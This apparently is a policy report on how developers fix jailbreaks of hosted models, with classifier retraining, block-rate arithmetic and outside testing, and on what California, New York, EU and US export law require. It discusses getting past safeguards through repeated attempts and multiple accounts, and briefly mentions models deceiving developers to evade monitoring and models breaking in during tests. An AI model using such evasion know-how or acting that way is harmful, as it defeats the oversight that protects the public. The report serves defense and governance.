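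The deadline is the hardest part of software disclosure to apply to jailbreaks. If a company misses it, a software researcher can publish the flaw in full, and this threat makes the company act. Publishing a working biological jailbreak in full could be indefensible however long the developer has delayed. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's terms, the finder would instead publish only a general description of the jailbreak. That is a weaker threat, but the developer would still have to explain to customers and governments why a jailbreak it had known about for months still worked.

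## Fixing a jailbreak and checking the fix

A developer that learns of a working jailbreak on its hosted model has to limit the harm with whatever it can change within hours. It also has to retrain the safeguards so that the jailbreak doesn't work again when the prompt is reworded. The retraining isn't finished until someone has tested the new safeguards on ordinary users' requests as well as attackers'.

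### Measures for the first hours

The quickest measure is to block the reported prompt and close the accounts using it. An attacker may get past the block by changing a few words, so it helps only briefly. Stronger measures also affect honest users. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company's choice depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how good and how general its answers are, how much work the response would take to build, and how much it would disrupt legitimate users. CNAS similarly wants the government to match its response to the jailbreak's severity, with options ranging from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

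| Measure | When it fits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported prompt | Nearly always, as a first step | Almost nobody |
| Restrict a feature | The jailbreak works only through that feature | Customers whose software relies on it |
| Send a whole subject to a weaker model | Attackers can disguise the harmful request but not its subject, and the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability | Everyone with a harmless question on that subject |
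| Limit the model to verified customers | The jailbreak reaches too many subjects to redirect them all | Users the provider hasn't verified |
| Suspend the model | The jailbreak gives serious help, many people could get it, and nothing narrower stops it | All users |

Some jailbreaks depend on a particular feature. Struppek and colleagues tried three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one relied on an option in the programming interface that chat users don't have. A provider could withdraw such an option while it works on a lasting repair. Anthropic took a similar step against distillation in September, when it stopped new customers of its programming interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Existing customers kept the feature for the time being because removing it would break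 some of their software.

Falling back to a weaker model is harder during an incident than in normal operation, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifier doesn't trigger the switch. The provider therefore has to redirect requests based on something the attacker can't easily disguise, such as their overall subject. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch was one such measure.

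Fable 5's suspension in June is a poor guide to when a developer should suspend a model, because it resulted from the government's nationality rule and nobody had shown that a narrower technical measure would fail.

Anthropic now promises to start putting preliminary measures in place against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Waiting for confirmation makes sense before a measure with serious downsides, but a provider can impose a temporary block with few downsides during the assessment, because it can lift the block the next day if it was a mistake.

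### Retraining on variants

A classifier trained only on the reported prompt may learn little more than its wording, so the developer has a language model write many variations on the prompt and trains the classifier on those.

Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts people wrote while attacking an early version of its classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, generated variations of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Dividing by date made sense because a real fix also has to handle later attacks. But the later prompts also came from people attacking the early version. Attackers will adapt to the new classifier, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

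Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, though deploying one can add days. Anthropic expects such adjustments to take 1 to 10 days in many cases, but weeks or months if an attack exposes a fundamental weakness and calls for a new kind of defense. The retrained classifier also raised more false alarms, blocking 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce that rate by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

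Before the classifier goes live, the developer should run it on the original prompt, on variations held out of training, and on old jailbreaks, since a change aimed at one weakness can reopen another. The developer should test it just as thoroughly on harmless requests close to the boundary, which for a fix like Fable 5's are ordinary debugging and code repair. Timm and colleagues advise developers to turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template and include it in tests of future models.

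An outside tester should then attack the repaired system with its own variations of the jailbreak. The developer's test variations usually come from the same source as its training data, so a classifier can do well on them without learning the general pattern. Anthropic has committed to sharing with the US government the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, and the government can test them independently.

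### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

The classifier Anthropic trained in June targets the behavior in Amazon's report, in which Fable found flaws in code that the researchers had asked it to repair. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8.

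Anthropic's retest had shown that Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding, so the fallback withholds very little for those flaws. The block matters for harder flaws that Fable can find and Opus 4.8 can't, but nobody has shown publicly that Amazon's technique got Fable to find any.

The fix caused more false alarms for programmers during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh them against the attacks prevented. It also didn't say how many attempts or variations the 99% figure is based on. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes both that figure and CAISI's praise for the safeguards to the company. CAISI's testing is still useful evidence, since it covered the old and the new safeguards and the government lifted its controls afterwards, but a result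 published by CAISI itself would be stronger evidence.

Two months later, Anthropic undid part of the repair by letting Fable 5.1's users search source code for vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. Anthropic didn't say how much of the 60% drop in false alarms came from the new rule and how much from a more precise classifier. Some of the false alarms after the June repair may therefore have come from the old rule itself, and retraining the classifier would not have fixed those.

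Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for requests that remained off limits because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. Two outside organizations tested the new safeguards, Gray Swan also tested them with automated attacks, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's scale, so the testers may have found jailbreaks at the level below.

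Unlike a jailbreak fix, the August update to the biology safeguards was meant to make the classifier block fewer requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It reported that fallbacks fell by 85%, but gave no figure for the harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the update. That figure is especially important when a change lets more requests through.

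### What a 99% block rate means

A block rate depends on which prompts the tester chose. In 2025, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, and its weapons classifiers blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting cases. The same classifiers blocked 98.3% of human-written attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty program, which means those attacks got through more than five times as often.

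If the figure for Fable 5 is exactly 99% and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one success reaches about 50% after 69 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker can do better or worse than this. If the classifier's output depends only on the wording, someone who sends the same wording 100 times still has only a 1% chance of getting through. But once an attacker finds a wording that works, they can reuse and share it until the provider notices.

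Attackers' skill also varies widely. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier classifier for chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifier on the first of eight questions, but only four of them got past it on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate. Even after they had passed the first seven questions, the last one took at least three hours of active work. An average success rate would hide these four people, who are the ones a developer has to worry about when testing for universal jailbreaks.

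Monitoring accounts lowers an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the provider closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance of success on that account is about 10% instead of 63%. The attacker needs ten accounts to get back to 63%, and the provider may notice that the accounts share a payment card or send similar prompts. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Distillers have used thousands of fake accounts, so closing accounts can't be the only defense.

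False alarms also make it harder to identify attackers by counting flags. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of a programmer's requests, and the programmer sends 1,000 requests in a week, they will get about ten flags and look much like the attacker. The provider therefore can't close accounts based on the number of flags alone, and its reviewers learn less from each flag as the classifier flags more routine coding.

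### Watching for the jailbreak to return

After fixing a jailbreak, the provider has to keep checking its traffic for the technique. The classifiers that review conversations afterwards can be larger and slower than the live ones, so they may catch a jailbreak that the live ones missed. Anthropic also hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and stolen access keys. It tests whether its safeguards work consistently across its products, because attackers can switch to the programming interface if a fix covers only the chat app.

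New models need the same check. When Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro harmful questions directly, it refused every one. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked 100% of the time without any change, and they estimated that it took an attacker about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

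DeepSeek can't fix copies of the weights that other people already hold. But the researchers sent their requests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a classifier or at least blocked a prompt that was already public. Other providers seem to block such prompts. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because providers patch them, so they mostly adapted the underlying techniques before testing.

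SpaceXAI seems to have partly repaired Grok's safeguards. With expert-guided attacks, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, which it tested two weeks later. In the other four domains, it found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 70.28 and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, where higher is better. F5 has a commercial interest in AI security, but its result points the same way as that of FAR.AI, a nonprofit.

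Biology was a reasonable place for SpaceXAI to start, given how much harm a biological weapon could do. But several of the techniques in FAR.AI's test worked across subjects. The results are consistent with a fix that made the system better at recognizing dangerous biology but left the same techniques usable for explosives or hacking, although they can't establish what SpaceXAI changed. Anyone checking a fix should therefore try the technique on subjects that the original report didn't mention.

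### Whether complete repair is possible

Few people who work on safeguards expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfect defenses. CNAS's explanation is that a model learns the line between permitted and forbidden requests from examples. Better examples bring the learned line closer to the right one, but people can write an unlimited number of requests, and the model will always misclassify some of them.

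The argument is persuasive that jailbreaks exist, but it doesn't establish how long it takes to find one, and developers can change that a great deal. Davies and the UK AISI team took more than 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier, and FAR.AI's cost estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

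Attacks can also become cheaper as methods improve, so estimates of what a jailbreak costs go out of date. CNAS sees Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, as the start of a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

Making jailbreaks take more time and effort stops people who would give up after an afternoon, and it gives monitoring more time to detect those who persist. It does much less against a state that can pay specialists for months.

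In 2025, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or up to about ten weeks a year. It still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because it thought a novice building a weapon would need the model's help over weeks or months, and each repair would interrupt that help. This reasoning applies poorly to hacking, because an attacker who gets a working exploit on the one day the jailbreak is available may not need the model again.

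## What the law requires developers to detect, report and fix

The two US state laws written for the most capable AI models, California's and New York's, would not have required Anthropic to report the jailbreak that Amazon found in June 2026. They require a report only after a disaster or an injury, or when a model deceives its developer. EU rules cover smaller harms and come closer to requiring developers to fix the problem. For an ordinary jailbreak of an American model, the developer's obligations to the US government depend mostly on what it has promised.

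### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, evaluates its safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects model weights from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and how outside assessors were involved. The law sets no minimum standard for the tests or the security, so a developer with weak tests could in principle comply by describing them accurately and carrying them out.

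SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" but doesn't define the phrase. Anthropic has never published the weights of Fable 5, though anyone can use the model. The sensible reading is that such weights are unreleased, since the danger is theft. A developer could still argue that it released the model by opening it to the public.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

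The remaining kind is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

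A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a developer that learned someone was about to use a jailbreak in an attack would not have to report it under this rule.

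Only California's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee can therefore sometimes disclose a jailbreak that the company has no duty to report.

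New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law.

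The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but gives the developer much less time to report one, 72 hours, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't wait for its investigation to finish. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements, which could perhaps cover serious jailbreaks that have not yet harmed anyone.

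Federal law could override both statutes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Trump administration wants one federal law instead of differing state laws, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's standard is in tension with that aim. Until Congress passes such a law, or a court finds a conflict with an existing one, developers have to plan for both state statutes. Each state can let developers meet its reporting rule by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

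### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Amendments delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems but not enforcement for general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other systems.

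The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers jailbreaks. Meta did not sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

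Before releasing a model, a signatory tests it with state-of-the-art methods and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must take measures such as strengthening the safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks.

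Of the three sets of rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to fix a jailbreak. But it doesn't set a specific number of days for the fix, and a developer can leave a jailbreak unfixed if the overall risk remains acceptable.

Signatories must also keep looking for problems after release. The Code suggests bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and monitoring of public forums. In most cases, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can measure what the model might do if jailbroken.

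These evaluators get legal protection that many people who find jailbreaks lack. A signatory may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing confidential user data. It also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, close to the 47 days that Mindgard gave Moonshot.

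Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code, yet their bounties for weapons jailbreaks forbid participants from publishing without consent. This may be consistent with the Code, because bounty participants are not necessarily the evaluators it protects, and publishing a biological jailbreak could fall under the exception. But it leaves participants unsure of their rights.

A signatory must say which attackers its security for model weights is meant to stop. These must include insiders and private groups, which the Code compares to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A signatory has to include states only if it expects them to attack. Anthropic would find it hard to deny expecting this, because it has warned that a state might steal Mythos 5's weights.

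The security duty ends for any model that is less capable than some open-weight model. Open-weight models were about three months behind on general ability in December 2026, so a developer that doesn't keep improving its models could be exempt fairly soon. It is unclear whether the open-weight model has to be better at everything, which matters because open-weight models are further behind in hacking.

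The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code, a signatory must report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, by these deadlines:

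| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must report an incident even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model contributed. The first report can leave out the root cause. The final report, due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident, must explain any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

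Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

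In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

### Applying the rules to three cases

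| Case | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester finds a jailbreak and nobody is harmed | No report | No report | No incident report, but the developer must update its safety report to the AI Office if the finding seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable |
| Someone uses a jailbreak in a real attack | Report within 15 days, but only if the harm is catastrophic; unclear when a person directs a cyberattack | The same test, within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days if the harm is serious |
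| Someone steals the weights | Report within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury | The same test, within 72 hours | Report within 5 days under the Code; the Act's own definition is less clear |

A jailbreak that causes no harm may still count in the EU as a "near miss", which the European Commission's Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. It is unclear how close to a serious incident the situation has to come. A tester working alone on an isolated machine endangers no one, but a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that stays online for a week plausibly endangers people.

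A developer must update its safety report within a "reasonable" time if a near miss materially undermines its reasons for considering the model safe enough. It must then send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Amazon's finding probably wouldn't have required an update if it was as narrow as Anthropic's retest suggests. A universal jailbreak like those UK AISI found while testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked on long hacking tasks, would be a stronger reason to update the report if someone found it after release.

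Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a hosted model and uses it to shut down a group of hospitals, causing $200 million in damage but no deaths or injuries. The developer would not have to report this in California or New York, because the damage is below $1 billion, but it would in the EU. The EU deadline would be five days instead of two if the disruption was not "irreversible", which might be the case if the hospitals restored their systems from backups.

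A cyberattack that uses a jailbroken model might not be reportable under the state laws, even if it causes $2 billion in damage. The model has to carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a criminal who picks the targets and checks each step is arguably supervising it. This condition suits an AI system acting by itself better than a jailbroken model, which criminals use to do what they want. The laws have no such condition for help with weapons.

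It is also unclear whether the actual harm must exceed the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. If an attack killed three people but could have killed hundreds, the developer could argue that no catastrophe had happened, while the state could argue that the risk of one had begun to cause harm.

The state laws are stricter than the industry's severity scales in one respect. The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other AI models could produce the same output. That comparison wouldn't count under these laws, although a comparison with a textbook would. Output from open-weight models doesn't count either, even though nobody can withdraw those models.

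The biggest gap in the state laws is their treatment of stolen weights. If a spy copied the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would not have to tell California until the theft resulted in a death or injury, and Anthropic might never learn what the thief did with them. This rule fits poorly with the Legislature's stated aim of informing authorities promptly about emerging risks. The definition in the section of SB 53 that protects employees also counts thefts that lead to property damage.

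The Code treats the theft of weights as reportable, and even unauthorized access to them can be reportable. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A developer could argue that a theft becomes reportable only once it causes one of the listed harms. The Commission could answer that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. A signatory that held off reporting a theft until this was settled would take a considerable risk.

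Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to be reported but may not require future incidents to be. Officials quoted in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* said OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in before going public, and Anthropic did the same for break-ins by its own models during testing.

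### Promises that a state can enforce

State laws in California and New York allow fines against a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If the developer promises in that framework to investigate every universal jailbreak within a week, it is legally required to do so.

But developers write their own frameworks and can weaken them, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and a state would have trouble enforcing the recommendations.

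Both states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew of a universal jailbreak but advertised its weapons safeguards as unbroken could violate this rule even if it didn't have to report the jailbreak.

### Promises to the federal government

On June 2, 2026, a week before Fable 5 launched, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. Such an order directs federal agencies and doesn't by itself bind private companies. Section 2(d) set up a clearinghouse for agencies to deal with cybersecurity vulnerabilities. By that description, it covers software flaws and is not the independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

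Anthropic agreed to take part in it on June 30, the day the government lifted its export controls. The company also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also provide staff and computing power for government testing.

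Anthropic's promise to notify covers much of what the state laws leave out, since a jailbreak can be significant before it harms anyone. But "significant" and "quickly" leave room for disagreement, and Anthropic named no penalty for breaking the promise. The government has leverage, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the company's commitments when he withdrew the controls. Anthropic wants strong regulation to make such rules binding on all frontier developers.

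The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended voluntary commitments to more companies on September 29. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check.

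### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI law because it already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

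A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law. Still, the inquiry gives developers a reason to be careful about their public claims. If a company describes its safeguards as stronger than its own tests show, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, even if nobody had used a jailbreak to do harm. A company that broke a public promise to report jailbreaks might face the same accusation. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

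### Whether liability discourages reports or encourages repairs

People harmed in an attack may also sue the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this could discourage companies from acknowledging jailbreak reports that might later count against them in court. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, the liability bill that OpenAI supported for a time, and its spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

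On the other hand, a company has more reason to fix a jailbreak if it may have to pay for the damage. State fines add little incentive. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the state can't impose it for leaving a jailbreak unfixed unless the company's framework promised a fix. A lawsuit after a major attack could cost far more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly agree, since they expect liability and regulatory pressure to push developers toward a shared disclosure system.

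Ignoring a report is also a poor way to avoid liability. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak in October 2025 and got no reply, but the email is still a record that the company was warned. Negligence cases often depend on what a company should have known as well as on what it knew, so an unanswered warning could look worse in court than one that led to an imperfect fix.

The fear of creating a record is more plausible for documents only the company has, such as the results of an internal test that broke the safeguards or a high severity score. Outsiders wouldn't know if staff stopped writing these down. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they don't prevent a plaintiff from using a report in court.

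New York's amendments let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, interpret this as an attempt to soften liability for those who report. The amendments also don't give private parties a right to sue over violations of the Act, though they leave other legal claims in place.

The case for keeping liability seems stronger, because liability has not yet been proven to harm reporting, and removing it would eliminate one of the few consequences developers face for leaving a known jailbreak unfixed.

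Lawmakers could make developers less reluctant to report problems, for example by barring plaintiffs from using a developer's report to the government as evidence of negligence. Plaintiffs could still sue over an unreasonable delay in fixing the problem. Lawmakers could also require developers to keep records. Signatories of the EU's Code already have to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, so a signatory that avoids writing things down risks breaking its commitments. Extending that duty to serious jailbreaks that testers report would cover the cases where developers can now most easily avoid keeping records.

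## When a government restricts a model: weights or access

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using export law, which covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Foreign users had been sending questions to the models and receiving answers, but the weights were not transferred. Lawyers disagree about whether providing those answers is an export. No court has ruled on the issue, and a bill that would largely settle it has not passed the Senate.

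### What a restriction can target

A government can restrict who may have a model's weights, which answers the model may give, or who may use the running model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes these three kinds of restriction to work out how far export law reaches. When a model is hosted, the kind of restriction also determines who is affected.

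| Target | Whom it binds | Whom it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The developer's foreign employees who can open the files; anyone who wants to run a copy abroad | Ordinary users in every country, because they never receive the weights |
| Particular outputs | The provider, which has to keep certain answers from foreign users | Foreign users with harmless requests, apart from false alarms |
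| Any use of the model | All foreign users, including the developer's own staff | US citizens and permanent residents, if the provider can tell who they are |

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But controlling them could exclude some of the researchers a developer needs to repair its safeguards, and over time would make foreign talent harder to recruit.

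A control on outputs is narrower, but it requires the provider to recognize the forbidden answers. The provider already uses classifiers for this, so the control is only as reliable as those classifiers.

A ban on use covers far more than logging in to a chat app. Many companies have built models into their own software, which may send requests automatically and switch to the newest model when one comes out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the June order, advises companies to find every tool that could call a restricted model and every foreign employee or contractor who could reach the model through those tools. An American company with one Canadian engineer might have a compliance problem even if the engineer had never opened Claude.

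### The export rules behind the order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. BIS can make a general rule, usually after publishing a proposal and waiting for comments, or send one company an "is informed" letter. The letter immediately requires the company to get a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

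Something can count as an export without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and much of the dispute over Fable depends on that word. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release requires the person to learn something about the technology itself. Under that explanation, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and potential access to technology is not one.

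BIS had also advised that renting out computing power is a service the regulations do not cover, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Companies have relied on this advice for cloud computing in general.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The United States once wrote an export control specifically for model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips and which the Biden administration published in its last days, in January 2025. A new entry on the export control list, ECCN 4E091, would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

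The entry left out open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. The rule would have controlled only weights that developers already guarded, and it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using a hosted model.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 19, 2026, when a new rule on chips removed ECCN 4E091 from the regulations (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

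The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026. Using it against Anthropic would have meant reviving a rule the administration had disowned, and the entry covered only the weights. Export law can still apply to weights after the entry's removal. BIS could presumably send a developer a letter about them, and giving a foreign national a copy is probably a release of technology.

### What Lutnick's letter relied on

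In a June 12 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreign nationals access without a license, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited two legal provisions. One lets BIS require licenses for items that military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, might use. The other concerns interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

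The military intelligence provision fits Lutnick's order poorly because it concerns particular users in particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government could answer that a ban on Chinese users alone would miss someone working for China who subscribes through a company in a third country. Lutnick wrote about this kind of "diversion" when he eased the controls on June 26. This is a fair argument for looking beyond the listed countries, but a much weaker one for excluding Anthropic's own foreign staff, whose identities the company already knows.

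Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, S&P Global reported. Even if he is right about the law, officials elsewhere in government who might have noticed the poor fit had no formal chance to object.

### Whether an answer releases the technology

A Fable user receives only text and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. According to the Harvard essay, it is therefore a stretch to say that letting someone use Fable releases the model's technology. If it doesn't, Commerce had no authority to stop foreign nationals inside the United States from using Fable. For foreign users abroad, the question is whether Anthropic "sent" the model out of the country, but the weights stayed on its servers in that case too.

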